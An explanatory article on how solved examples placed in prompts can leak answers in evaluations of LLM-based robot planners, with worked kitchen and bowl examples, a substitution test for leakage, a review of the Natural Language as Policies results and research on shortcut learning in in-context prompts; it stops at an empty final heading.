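# How examples in the prompt can give away answers in tests of LLM-based robot planners, and how to control for it

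## What does an example in a robot planner's prompt do?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and many current models also take images. An LLM planner is a language model, with or without vision, that chooses a robot's actions as a list of skills, a program or direct motion targets. Often the model hasn't been trained on the particular robot, so robotics researchers describe the robot, the scene and the job in a prompt, which is the input the model processes before it answers.

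Many of these prompts also contain an exemplar, which is a solved task placed before the test task. It consists of an instruction and a plan that carries it out. (Papers also use "demonstration" and "in-context example".) Researchers include exemplars because they usually raise the share of tasks that a planner completes, but they also make the result harder to interpret. A planner that succeeds with a similar solved task in its prompt may have worked out a new plan or adapted the old one. Adapting is good enough for a robot that repeats the same few jobs all day, but it is much weaker evidence that the planner could handle a job it hasn't been shown.

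### What the planner receives and what it returns

The usual prompt has changed little in four years. The prompt in *LLM-Planner* (Song, Sadler and colleagues, 2022) explains the job and lists the allowed actions, then gives examples, followed by the test task. A planner template in *KinDER* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning for robots, has slots for the allowed actions, the visible objects, the task description and in-context examples.

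The model can receive the scene as text or as images. In the object-rearranging tests in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025), the prompt includes every object's current location because the model has to give coordinates when it puts something down. In *EmbodiedBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the model the current camera image, the instruction, examples and the action history, plus a list of valid skills for household tasks.

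In the simplest arrangement, the model returns a list of skills. A skill is a ready-made behaviour, such as picking up an apple, that a separate controller carries out. In *LOTA-BENCH*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2024) gave their planner 214 skills in one simulated household. The model picks one skill, the software appends it to the prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model picks "done".

Other planners return a program. In *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), models wrote Python code that calls perception and control functions, such as one that finds a named object in a camera image and another that computes the joint angles needed to bring the gripper to a given position. The robot then runs the code.

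A planner can also return motion targets directly, with no skill or program in between. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators*, Kwon, Di Palo and Johns (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could produce a dense sequence of gripper poses for 30 everyday tasks, such as wiping a plate with a sponge. In the manipulation tests of Yang and colleagues, each action is a row of seven numbers, such as [57, 61, 20, 10, 60, 25, 1]: three for position, three for orientation and one for whether the gripper is open. In *RoboARCade*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that command the gripper in a closed loop, receiving new camera images after each movement.

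An example has the same form as the answer. It may be a short list of skills, a piece of code, rows of numbers, or, in one condition that Sharma and colleagues ran, an entire successful episode with its images and commands.

### One prompt, with and without an exemplar

Here is a made-up prompt for a planner that returns a list of skills:

```
A one-armed robot works in a kitchen.
Actions: find(object), pick(object), place(object, location), open(location)
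Objects: mug, plate, apple, shelf, table, fridge (closed)
Task: put the plate on the table
Plan:
```

And here is the same prompt with an exemplar:

```
A one-armed robot works in a kitchen.
Actions: find(object), pick(object), place(object, location), open(location)
Objects: mug, plate, apple, shelf, table, fridge (closed)
Example task: put the mug on the shelf
Example plan: find(mug), pick(mug), find(shelf), place(mug, shelf)
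Task: put the plate on the table
Plan:
```

A correct answer to both prompts is find(plate), pick(plate), find(table), place(plate, table). With the second prompt, a model can produce this plan by replacing "mug" with "plate" and "shelf" with "table". If the test task were instead to put the apple in a closed fridge, the same kind of substitution would produce a plan that fails because it never opens the fridge. If the robot also needs a free hand to open the door, it has to do so before it picks up the apple, and the example doesn't show this.

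A zero-shot test gives the model no exemplars, though the prompt still contains an instruction in ordinary language. A one-shot test gives one exemplar, and a few-shot test gives several. The terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, where few-shot typically meant 10 to 100 demonstrations. *The Prompt Report* (2024) quotes a passage showing that the GPT-3 researchers meant the labels to leave open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises a pattern from training.

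Some exemplars also contain a reasoning trace, the written intermediate steps between the task and its plan, which gives the model more to learn from and more to copy. In the kitchen example, the steps might be that the gripper is empty, the mug is within reach, and the robot should therefore pick up the mug before going to the shelf. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the general technique, chain-of-thought prompting, as giving the model demonstrations with a question, intermediate reasoning steps and an answer.

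Whether copying works depends on how the example relates to the test task. A task family is a set of tasks solved by the same procedure with different objects or positions. Putting a mug on a shelf and putting a plate on a table belong to one family, while putting an apple in a closed fridge belongs to another. The household dataset ALFRED, which Choi and colleagues used, has seven task types that are close to families, including "Heat & Place" and "Cool & Place".

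A layout is one arrangement of the objects in a task. The tabletop tests in *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* (2025) use ten tasks, each with two sets of coloured blocks and bowls that a simulator places at random. Each placement is a new layout, but the task, such as sorting blocks by colour, stays the same.

Researchers can test a planner in hundreds of new layouts without giving it any new kind of task. Choi and colleagues ran one planner, built on the model LLaMA 2 13B, in rooms that appeared in the data they drew examples from and in rooms that did not. It completed 17.82% of tasks in the familiar rooms and 17.70% in the new ones. They say the results were similar because the two sets differ in their visual scenes but not in their task types.

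### What an exemplar can teach and what it can give away

Part of what an example teaches is the output format, which has little to do with solving the test task. A robot controller may accept pick(plate) but reject grab(plate), or it may need a list in square brackets where the model would otherwise write a sentence. A model that chooses the right actions will still fail if it gets these details wrong. Teaching them is a legitimate use of an example, and a test without that help arguably measures how well the model predicts a programmer's conventions.

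CaP-X tests examples that are close to pure instruction of this kind. They show how to call low-level functions, and a model can gain from them without having seen any robot task solved. In one test condition, the functions' documentation includes these usage examples. In another, Fu and colleagues removed them and left only the function definitions and descriptions. Average success was lower without the examples.

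Examples can also teach preconditions, which are what must be true before an action will work. In the household simulator that Yang and colleagues used, the robot can hold only one object at a time, so a plan that picks up a second object before putting down the first will fail. An example plan shows the right order without stating the rule. Researchers can instead state the rule in the prompt. A prompt in *UniDomain* (2025), a paper on robot task planning, lists the actions of a single-armed robot and adds a common-sense limit on when it can pick up another object.

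A general strategy is harder to classify. In one exemplar from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the robot picks up a hook, pulls a box with it and puts the hook back on a rack. If the test task requires a hook in a new combination of steps, the exemplar shows how to use the tool, but the planner still has to work out the rest. If the task is to fetch a different box in the same way, the exemplar contains the entire plan except for the colour of the box. The exemplar's text is the same in both cases, so it isn't possible to tell from the exemplar alone whether it gives away the answer.

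Song and colleagues call examples an important source of task-specific information. They argue that a plan for cooking an egg is likely to help a planner cook a potato more than a plan for cleaning a plate would. Choosing similar examples is sensible when the goal is for the robot to succeed, but in a test of planning it fills the prompt with the examples that leave the planner least to work out.

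Exemplar leakage occurs when an example in the prompt contains information that lets a planner reach the right plan without solving the test task. The most obvious case is leaking a whole plan, but reasoning steps, object shapes and object counts can leak too.

### Leakage through the prompt and contamination of training data

Exemplar leakage resembles data contamination, a better-known problem. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, defines contamination as the inadvertent inclusion of test samples in a model's training text. In both cases the model has had access to the answer, or something close to it. With leakage, the answer is in the prompt rather than the training text, and this difference determines what an experimenter can do about it.

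Because a leaking exemplar is part of the prompt, anyone who has the prompt can read the exemplar, delete it or replace it, then rerun the same model on the same tasks. Editing the prompt cannot remove contamination, which is in the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Outsiders often cannot even tell whether a closed model is contaminated, because they cannot inspect its training data. For that reason, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, accept "unknown" as a valid entry in the disclosure form they propose for published scores.

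Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination and argue that a private test set prevents only the direct kind, in which the test items themselves enter the training data. A model may still have seen a template so often in training that a new item built on it requires little reasoning. An exemplar from the same task family gives the model a similar pattern in the prompt. Angulo and colleagues also count answers that the model finds during the test, for example through a web search or in leftover files. Exemplar leakage also happens during the test, but the experimenter supplies the leaked information in the prompt.

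In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had to deal with contamination because classic control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, appear often in the text that language models train on. They kept two of these problems and added a new one, based on pinball machines, that none of the models had seen before. In it, the model works a set of flippers to keep a ball in the air for as long as possible.

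A zero-shot test removes exemplar leakage but not contamination. Choi and colleagues show how much knowledge in a model's weights can improve its performance. They trained a LLaMA 1 model with 30 billion parameters on ALFRED's training tasks, then tested it on other ALFRED tasks with no exemplars in the prompt. The training raised its success rate from 13.66% to 60.08%. This training was deliberate and disclosed, so it was not contamination, but if a model had been trained this way without disclosure, its zero-shot results would look the same from outside.

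Comparing two prompts on the same model keeps the weights constant, so training-data contamination alone cannot explain a difference in results. An example in the prompt might still cue a solution the model had memorised, which is one reason to prefer new test tasks even when comparing only prompts.

What counts as leakage also depends on the claim. Angulo and colleagues treat prior access to information as contamination only when it lets a system reach its score without relying on the claimed capability. By the same standard, a researcher who claims that a planner works when shown a similar task can freely use a similar example. The example becomes a problem when the researcher or a reader takes the score as evidence that the planner can work out new tasks.

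### How researchers score success, and what a higher score means

A test run, or episode, starts from some layout and ends when the planner declares the task finished or uses up its budget. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot fully reaches the goal. In LoTa-Bench, software compares the simulator's final state with a stored goal condition, such as a cupcake being inside the fridge. Yang and colleagues score an episode 1 if the robot has carried out the instruction and 0 otherwise.

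Some published "success" figures use a more lenient measure. Choi and colleagues report the average share of subgoals completed on one of their two datasets, and the 49.8% that Sharma and colleagues report for the model GPT-6 Astra also counts subtasks. One of Sharma and colleagues' tasks is to set up a laboratory machine by placing a plate, closing a lid, securing a latch and turning a knob. An episode that gets as far as the latch earns partial credit under their measure but would add nothing to a success rate as defined here.

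Both kinds of score depend on what the robot achieved in the scene, not on how the planner arrived at its plan. Suppose a planner completes 40 of 100 tasks without an exemplar and 70 with one. The same 30-point rise could have different causes. The model may have failed the extra tasks because it wrote grab(plate) where the robot accepts only pick(plate). In that case, it could already plan those tasks, and the exemplar just taught it the right action name. Or the model may have put valid actions in the wrong order, then succeeded with the exemplar by replacing the nouns in a working plan. In that case, it still cannot plan those tasks.

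Real results leave the same ambiguity. With ten exemplars in the prompt, GPT-4o completed 64% of the basic household tasks in EmbodiedBench and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 72%. Without exemplars, success dropped to around 40%. These models are from 2024, and current ones may need less help, but their results would be just as hard to interpret. When Yang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's failures in this household setting, the most common planning errors were missing steps and invalid actions, in almost equal numbers. An exemplar could reduce the invalid actions by teaching the simulator's rules, and the missing steps by supplying them.

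LoTa-Bench's software restricts the model's output to skills on the list, so the planner cannot use a wrong action name even in a zero-shot test. Success still mostly rose as Choi and colleagues increased the number of examples from 0 to 30, so the examples conveyed more than action names. The choice of examples also mattered, with the same model's success rate on ALFRED ranging from 9.62% to 17.79% across different random sets of 12. These results do not show whether the better sets taught the model more about the household or gave away more of the plans.

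Berman and colleagues found a version of the problem with practice runs instead of examples. Each model received a map of a hallway and had to plan a robot's full sequence of movements before the robot set off. A few practice runs on the same course improved every model's performance. On longer courses, two of the strongest models failed every trial even after twenty practice runs, and Berman and colleagues concluded that the models were learning a specific sequence and were not yet general planners. The longer courses were also harder, which may partly explain the failures. But practice runs are a model's own attempts, so they contain no working plan to reuse if the model never completes the course.

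## How can one example give away the answer to a test task?

Suppose a robot arm works at a table that holds two balls, a cube and a bowl. Its prompt contains this exemplar, with a short reasoning trace between the task and the plan:

```
Actions: pick(object), place(object, location)
Example objects: red ball, blue ball, green cube, bowl
Example task: put every round object in the bowl
Example reasoning: Balls are round and cubes are not. The round objects
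  are the red ball and the blue ball. Each one needs a pick and a place.
Example plan: pick(red ball), place(red ball, bowl),
  pick(blue ball), place(blue ball, bowl)
```

In the prompt, the test task comes after the example and has its own objects and instruction. The two tasks may share reasoning steps, object shapes, the number of objects or smaller details such as names. Anything they share can give the model a task shortcut, a way to reach the right plan by reusing features of the example without solving the test task.

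### Shared reasoning steps

If the test task has the same instruction but new objects, the model only has to find the balls in the new scene, because the example already contains the rest of the reasoning. If the instruction changes to "put every square object in the bowl", the model can reuse the same sentences and change the adjective. If the robot has to move the heaviest object, the trace helps little because it contains no comparison of weights.

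Some parts of a trace also carry over to more test tasks than others. "Balls are round and cubes are not" is true in any scene, while the sentence about the red ball and the blue ball is useful only if the test scene contains those two balls.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, wrote a series of traces that ranged from general to very narrow. Their tasks came from Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which a hand moves one block at a time to build stacks. One trace showed how to solve any Blocksworld problem by taking every stack apart and then building the required ones. A narrower trace covered only problems in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack. In the narrowest, the goal stack was also always in alphabetical order, so the plan hardly depended on the test task and the model only had to keep adding the next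 letter until none were left.

A trace can help a model without giving away the answer. On the single-stack problems, GPT-4 solved 3.8% with no exemplar, 59.3% with the single-stack trace and 51.3% with the general method. A model that applies a general method to a new arrangement of blocks does some of the planning itself, whereas the single-stack trace leaves it much less to do. The last two scores are too close to tell from them alone which trace was in the prompt.

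### Shared object shapes

The bowl exemplar pairs the word "round" with an action, putting round things in the bowl and leaving the cube where it is. If every test scene has balls to move and cubes to leave, a model can succeed by following the rule "balls go in the bowl" without using the instruction. That rule fails if the instruction is to put every object with corners in the bowl.

Shape words also involve judgement calls, and an example in the prompt can settle them. *VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced VIMA-Bench, a simulated tabletop benchmark with 17 tasks. In one task, the robot has to put every object with the same "profile" as a container into that container. The benchmark sorts profiles into rectangular (such as blocks and pallets), circular (rings and bowls) and everything else. A model can't be sure from the instruction that a ring and a bowl have the same profile,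 because that is a convention of the benchmark.

An example with a rectangular container can teach the model this convention, which seems fair. But if the test container is rectangular too, the example also shows which kinds of object to move. If the test container were a bowl, the model would have to apply the convention to shapes it hasn't seen sorted.

### Shared object counts

Each round object takes two steps, a pick and a place, so a scene with *n* round objects needs a plan of 2*n* steps. The example in the prompt has two round objects and four steps. A model that copies this four-step pattern will produce a plan of the right length whenever the test scene also has two round objects. If the scene has three, the plan will be two steps too short, and if it has one, the plan will be two steps too long.

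Models need some help with stopping. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) describes an early LLM planner that scores possible skills one at a time and ends its plan by choosing "done". In a text-only simulation with no examples in the prompt, the planner got 52% of its plans right when the researchers ignored whether it stopped, but only 10% when it also had to choose "done". An example can properly teach the model to end plans with "done", since that is a matter of format, but it gives away part of the answer if it also shows that this particular plan ends after the fourth step.

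A planner's success can depend heavily on whether the example and the test task involve the same number of objects. In a text-based household simulation, GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the example in the prompt placed one object and the test task required placing two, according to *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024).

For an example to give away the answer, its plan must act on the same number of objects as the test task's plan, but the scenes can hold different numbers of objects. Adding five cubes to the bowl scene raises the object count from four to nine without changing the plan. Two scenes can also have the same number of objects but need unrelated plans. *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity* (2025) includes a Blocksworld problem with six blocks, five of them in one stack,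 whose solution takes ten moves. When the prompt contained an example with the same number of blocks and similar-looking conditions but an unrelated plan, the model got the problem wrong. With an example that had a different number of blocks but a similar sequence of moves, the model found a correct plan. This is a single illustration, but it shows why comparing the number of objects in two scenes is a poor way to check for leakage.

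### Names, positions and order

If the exemplar and the test scene both contain a red ball and a bowl, the model can reuse parts of the plan word for word. Shared names can also hurt the planner's performance. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* warns that examples which overuse the test's objects tend to bias the planner towards them. If every example is about apples, the planner's scores for apples will be skewed.

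Positions matter most for planners that return coordinates, because they have to supply a start and an end point for each movement. A list of skills contains no numbers to copy. If the bowl is in the same place in the example and the test, the model can copy every end point and only has to find the balls. Placing the objects at random prevents this, but the model may still copy a direction or an offset, such as releasing each ball a few centimetres above the rim.

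The order of placement doesn't matter when balls go into a bowl, but working it out is most of the task when blocks go into a stack. A prompt gives away the order when that order follows something visible in the prompt, as with the alphabetical stacks that Stechly and colleagues used. The same would happen if a benchmark's software always listed the blocks in the order in which the robot should stack them. A model that worked down the list would get every stack right, possibly without anyone noticing the flaw.

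### What a program that only copies can solve

A program that can't plan makes these shortcuts easier to see. The template-copy baseline copies the exemplar's plan and replaces its object names with names from the test task. This version replaces each name with that of the first unused object in the test scene whose name ends in the same word, such as "ball" in "red ball". If an exemplar object appears again, the program reuses the earlier replacement. It doesn't process the instruction or the reasoning trace.

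The first test has the same instruction, shapes and counts as the exemplar:

```
Objects: yellow ball, white ball, black cube, bowl
Task: put every round object in the bowl
Correct plan:  pick(yellow ball), place(yellow ball, bowl),
               pick(white ball), place(white ball, bowl)
Template copy: pick(yellow ball), place(yellow ball, bowl),
               pick(white ball), place(white ball, bowl)
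```

The program succeeds. A language model that succeeds here may have planned, but the task gives no evidence that it did.

The second test adds a ball:

```
Objects: yellow ball, white ball, purple ball, black cube, bowl
Task: put every round object in the bowl
Correct plan:  pick(yellow ball), place(yellow ball, bowl),
               pick(white ball), place(white ball, bowl),
               pick(purple ball), place(purple ball, bowl)
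Template copy: pick(yellow ball), place(yellow ball, bowl),
               pick(white ball), place(white ball, bowl)
```

Every step of the copied plan is correct, but the purple ball is still on the table at the end, so the episode counts as a failure.

In the third test the round objects have other names:

```
Objects: orange, marble, black cube, bowl
Task: put every round object in the bowl
Correct plan:  pick(orange), place(orange, bowl),
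               pick(marble), place(marble, bowl)
Template copy: no plan (the scene has no object called "ball")
```

The lookup fails here even though the exemplar's plan has the right structure. A language model would not have this problem, because it has learned from its training text that oranges and marbles are round. The program's failure is therefore weak evidence of how much planning this test requires from a model.

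The fourth test has a different instruction:

```
Objects: yellow ball, white ball (taped to the table),
         can (lying on its side), bowl
Task: put every object that would roll off a tilted table in the bowl
Correct plan:  pick(yellow ball), place(yellow ball, bowl),
               pick(can), place(can, bowl)
Template copy: pick(yellow ball), place(yellow ball, bowl),
               pick(white ball), place(white ball, bowl)
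```

The copied plan has the right length and uses valid actions, but the robot tries to pick up a ball that is taped down and leaves the can behind. To plan correctly, a planner has to consider how each object would behave on a slope, which the example doesn't cover.

The tape and the can are essential to the fourth test because rewording an instruction removes a shortcut only if the right answer changes too. If the scene had only two loose balls and a cube, the program would still pass under the new instruction, because the two balls would be the objects that would roll off a tilted table.

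### The substitution test for leakage

The four tests suggest that, in general, an example gives away the answer to a test task if a fixed substitution turns the example's plan into a correct plan for that task.

More formally, let *P* be the exemplar's plan, and let *s* be a table that pairs each object name in *P* with a name from the test scene. Replacing the names gives a new plan, *s*(*P*). The exemplar leaks the answer if *s*(*P*) reaches the test goal and a rule fixed in advance produced *s* without using that goal. In the first test, the rule pairs the red ball with the yellow ball, the blue ball with the white ball, and the bowl with the bowl.

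The rule must be fixed because, if it could depend on the right answer, an exemplar would count as leaking whenever its plan had the same pattern of actions as the correct one. In the fourth test, for example, replacing the blue ball with the can gives the correct plan. But to choose that substitution, a planner must first work out that the can will roll and the taped ball won't, which is the task itself.

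An exemplar that fails the condition can still give away part of the answer. The plan has three names to replace, and the fourth test has four objects, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to fill the plan with different objects. Two of them are correct, since the yellow ball and the can may go into the bowl in either order. A model that kept the exemplar's pattern and guessed the objects would therefore succeed one time in 12. Without the exemplar, it would also have to work out how many steps the plan needs and what each step does.

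Whether a task counts as leaked also depends on how much the rule can do. A rule with a list of round everyday objects would solve the third test, and one that could repeat a pick and a place for every matching object would solve the second. With enough abilities like these, the rule becomes a planner, and then its success no longer shows that the exemplar leaked the answer. (In classical planning, adapting an old plan to a new problem can in the worst case be as hard as planning from scratch.) Researchers who apply the condition should therefore publish the rule along with the result. Success by the template-copy baseline clearly shows a leak, but when it fails, a language model may still have found a shortcut that the program was too simple to use.

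Reasoning traces need to be checked separately, because a trace can give away the answer even when the plan doesn't. In the second test, the exemplar's plan is too short to solve the test task, but its trace ends with "Each one needs a pick and a place." A model that applies this sentence to three balls will produce all six steps. Changing the number of objects would therefore detect a model that copies the plan, but not one that copies the reasoning.

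### When the exemplar supplies only the hard step

Leakage can also be partial. Suppose the bowl starts upside down, and the robot has an extra action for turning things over. The exemplar's plan now has five steps:

```
turn_over(bowl), pick(red ball), place(red ball, bowl),
pick(blue ball), place(blue ball, bowl)
```

The test scene has three balls and another upside-down bowl. The template-copy baseline fails because it leaves a ball behind. A language model might copy the first step from the example and then correctly add a pick and a place for each ball. It would get full credit for a seven-step plan, even though the copied step was the only difficult one.

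The difficult step varies by model and can be identified by running the model without the exemplar. If the model always leaves out turning the bowl over, but includes it when the exemplar shows it, the exemplar has supplied that step. If the model includes the step without the exemplar, the exemplar gave away nothing that was needed to produce it.

*JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with a current model, GPT-6 Astra, which controlled a simulated two-armed robot. In one task, the robot had to flip a tile and add it to the end of a row. A single arm cannot turn the tile to the necessary angle and still put it in place, so the task needs both arms. Without a demonstration, the model never passed the tile from one arm to the other.

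Wang and colleagues then put a successful episode of the same task in the prompt, as 16 images in one condition and as text in another. They told the model that the demonstration came from a different episode and that it should follow the order and geometry but not copy the coordinates. In both conditions the model now used both arms, one to flip the tile and set it down in the middle of the table, and the other to carry it to the row. The model picked up this strategy even though the text version never described a handover and only listed coordinates, in which the left hand opened at a point where the right hand later closed. Removing the explanations from an example is evidently not enough to hide how it solves the task.

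Both attempts then failed at the last step. In the demonstration, the robot grips the tile upright to push it into the row. The model didn't copy this, knocked the row over and scored 0. The success rate therefore doesn't reveal the leak, even though the demonstration supplied the handover, a step the model had never found by itself. If the final push had worked, the copied handover would have turned a failure into a complete success.

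A demonstration also helps the model little when the scene differs from the one demonstrated. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a successful episode of the test task, the model used it as a procedure for that specific task. They list situations outside the demonstration as one of the three main causes of failure.

### A published case: *Natural Language as Policies*

The bowl exemplar is invented, but published tests have used prompts much like it. *Natural Language as Policies* (Mikami, Melnik and colleagues, 2024) tested a planner on 15 of the 17 tasks in VIMA-Bench, with one exemplar in each prompt. Its main model was GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced, so the scores are weak evidence of what planners can do today. The paper is still useful because it states which exemplar was used for each test task.

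Mikami and colleagues converted the images in each task to text that gave every object's shape, texture and position. The model then wrote out its reasoning and a complete plan with coordinates, and the robot carried out the plan without sending any feedback to the model. The researchers wrote the exemplars' reasoning traces by hand, one for each kind of task. For comparison, they also tested the exemplar with only the trace removed. They made at least 30 attempts at each task.

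Twelve of the test tasks had a matched exemplar, meaning one from the same task family as the test. The other three had a mismatched exemplar, picked by hand from a similar task in a different family with the same robot and actions. The prompt included a warning that the examples might come from a totally different task and an instruction to extract skills from them.

These are seven of the 15 results:

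| Test task | Task in the exemplar | Success with the trace | Success without the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put all objects with the container's shape into it | The same | 80% | 10% |
| Sweep a stated number of objects into a region without passing a line | The same | 47% | 17% |
| Rotate an object by a stated angle | The same | 93% | 93% |
| Stack objects in the order shown in a series of images | The same | 0% | 0% |
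| Put all objects with the container's texture into it | Matching by shape | 71% | 3% |
| Sweep a stated number of objects into a region without touching a line | Sweeping without passing a line | 3% | 0% |
| Move an object along the path shown in a series of images | Rearranging objects, then putting them back | 12% | 0% |

When the exemplar matched the task, success averaged 59% with the trace and 32% without it. When the exemplar was mismatched, success averaged 29% with the trace and 1% without it.

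In the shape task, the prompt always included the exemplar's plan, but without the trace the model succeeded only 10% of the time, so copying the plan clearly wasn't enough. The trace gives a method (identify the container, look for objects with a similar profile and put them in it). It also gives judgments about particular shapes, such as that blocks match the square container, that a frame and a square have something in common, and that a pentagon should stay where it is. A model could reuse those judgments in a test with another square container, but it would have to apply the method afresh if the container were a bowl. Mikami and colleagues don't report success by container shape, so the 80% success rate could come from either the method or the judgments.

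In the sweeping exemplar, three objects match the description but only two need to be swept. The trace continues "we need sweep only two, so we ignore 8", where 8 is the third object's number. Jiang and colleagues designed the task so that the amount in the instruction can be "any", "one", "two", "three" or "all". Copying the exemplar's count would therefore work in some test episodes but not in others, such as those that require three objects. If the successes were concentrated in the two-object episodes, it would suggest copying, but the paper gives only a single figure of 47% for all episodes.

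That trace also mixes a general rule with facts about one scene. The rule, which works anywhere, is to start a sweep slightly behind the object, on the side away from the goal. The statement that the robot should sweep one object from bottom to top is right only when the goal region is above that object.

Mikami and colleagues call the texture task novel, but its instruction differs from the exemplar's by one word. VIMA-Bench's shape instruction is to put all objects with the same *profile* as the container into it, and the texture instruction replaces "profile" with "texture". A model could adapt the trace by making the same change throughout, though it would still have to find the right objects. Mikami and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and call this task less crucial as a test of novelty. The 71% is good evidence that GPT-3.5 could adapt a written procedure to a closely related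 task, but much weaker evidence that it could work out a new procedure.

The two sweeping instructions also differ by one word ("exceeding" versus "touching"), yet the model succeeded only 3% of the time when it had to avoid touching the line. Mikami and colleagues attribute this to the new idea of avoiding a collision. In that respect, the task resembles the tilted-table test, where the wording and objects look familiar but the exemplar's reasoning leads to the wrong plan. The task may also just be hard, since two other systems in their comparison scored 0% on it, including VIMA, which Jiang and colleagues had trained on the benchmark's other tasks.

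The last task in the table provides the strongest evidence for more than simple substitution. When Mikami and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, success at following a path rose from 12% to 90%, with the same kind of exemplar about rearranging objects. Both tasks involve taking a target position from an image and moving an object there, but the exemplar's plan also puts everything back at the end, which the test doesn't require. GPT-4 evidently reused the relevant step and left out the rest, although the 90% comes from only ten attempts.

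None of this shows that the matched exemplars leaked whole plans. Mikami and colleagues print their prompt with placeholders where the object lists and the exemplar's plan would go, so a reader can't apply the substitution test to it. They also didn't run any test task once with a matched exemplar and again with a mismatched one, or run any without an exemplar. The averages of 59% and 29% therefore come from different sets of tasks. Instruct2Act, an earlier planner that writes code and had its own prompts, scored 80% on the first set and 38% on the second, so harder tasks probably explain at least part of the gap.

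## Which features of an example do language models copy?

Models don't always use the shortcuts in their exemplars. For example, GPT-3.5 mostly failed Mikami and colleagues' shape task when its exemplar contained a plan but no reasoning trace. To find out which parts of an exemplar a model uses, researchers change one part and check whether the answers change. They first did this with classification tasks, where the answer is a single word, and later with plans and images.

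### Planted cues in text classification

*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong et al., 2023) tested whether models pick up irrelevant cues from exemplars. In most of the tasks, the model saw four labelled exemplars and then had to label a film or product review as positive or negative. The researchers chose one label and added a cue to the end of the exemplars with that label, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." If only the positive exemplars have the cue, a model can label a review by its content or by whether it contains the cue, and both rules fit every exemplar.

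To tell which rule a model follows, Tang and colleagues added the same cue to test reviews with the opposite label. Only a model that goes by the content will label these reviews correctly.

The cues sharply reduced accuracy. The largest model, OPT-13B, labelled 96% of ordinary reviews correctly on one film dataset, but its accuracy fell by 21 points with the cue word and 34 points with the cue sentence. On another film dataset, GPT2-large's accuracy fell from 63% to 22% with the cue word alone. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model was using the cue word to choose the label, not just being confused by it.

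Two control tests support this reading, since the large drops in accuracy occurred only when the cue appeared in both the exemplars and the test reviews. Accuracy mostly changed by less than five points when the cue appeared only in the exemplars, and by less than four when it appeared only in the test reviews.

Even subtle or infrequent cues misled the models. One marked exemplar out of eight was enough, and a writing style, such as Shakespearean English, also worked. Choosing the exemplars that gave the best accuracy on ordinary reviews didn't remove the effect. In a robot prompt, an unintended regularity could also mislead the model, for instance if every exemplar that uses the drawer happens to mention a blue object.

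Tang and colleagues also concluded that larger models rely more on cues, but their results are mixed. The smallest model, GPT2-base, lost almost no accuracy on film reviews with the cue word, but only because it was already guessing. Within the OPT family, the cue sentence reduced accuracy on product reviews by 50 points for the smallest model and 35 for the largest. In a different task, finding the director's name in a sentence, the loss from a planted word shrank from 16 points to 7 as the OPT models grew. GPT-2 and OPT are also far weaker than current models, so these experiments show that the shortcut exists but not how often a planner would use it today.

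### Exemplars with the wrong answers

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 exemplars from each of 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, then replaced the correct labels with random ones, leaving the inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points. Even when every label was wrong, some models kept more than 90% of the benefit of having exemplars, although GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification.

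Other parts of the exemplars mattered more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to generate the label. When Min and colleagues listed only inputs or only labels, the models did about as well as with no exemplars, or worse. The models seem to have taken the topic, the set of possible answers and the format from the prompt, having already learned in training to label an enthusiastic review as positive.

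This seems to conflict with the results for planted cues, which can only work if a model uses the pairing of inputs and labels. One possible explanation is that random labels follow no rule, so the model falls back on what it learned in training, whereas a planted cue is a simple rule that holds throughout the prompt.

How closely the exemplars resemble the test input also matters. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) selected exemplars that were similar to the test input and then randomised their labels. Performance dropped significantly on almost all the datasets tested. Robotics researchers often select exemplars the same way, as in LLM-Planner, so the content of the example answers may matter most in their prompts.

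Min and colleagues did not test tasks with open-ended answers, and a plan is much harder to recall from training than the word "positive". They do mention later work on reasoning traces, in which attaching a trace from a different example hurt performance significantly, but putting wrong equations in the trace hurt it less than expected. This fits the idea that models copy the general form of an exemplar's solution more readily than its details.

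*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), sorts such findings by where the shortcut comes from. Some shortcuts, which the survey calls instinctive, are preferences a model already has from training, such as favouring common labels or the last option in a list. Others, including the planted cues, are acquired from the exemplars. The acquired shortcuts listed in the survey include particular words, writing style, the position of the answer, the concepts that go with each label, and the frequency of each answer. If answer A appears more often in the exemplars, a model leans towards A even when B is right.

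Several of these have counterparts in robot prompts. The rule "balls go in the bowl" ties a concept to an action, and if every example in a prompt ends at the same shelf, the model may put the next object there too. These are analogies, though, because the language tasks covered by the survey don't include planning.

Song and colleagues attribute acquired shortcuts to skewed exemplars, so whoever writes the prompt can address the problem. They also report that larger models are often more prone to shortcuts. Drawing on earlier work, they suggest this may be because larger models are better at picking up new rules from exemplars, including bad rules. If so, the models that learn best from exemplars are also the most affected when an exemplar leaks the answer.

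### Similar descriptions and similar plans

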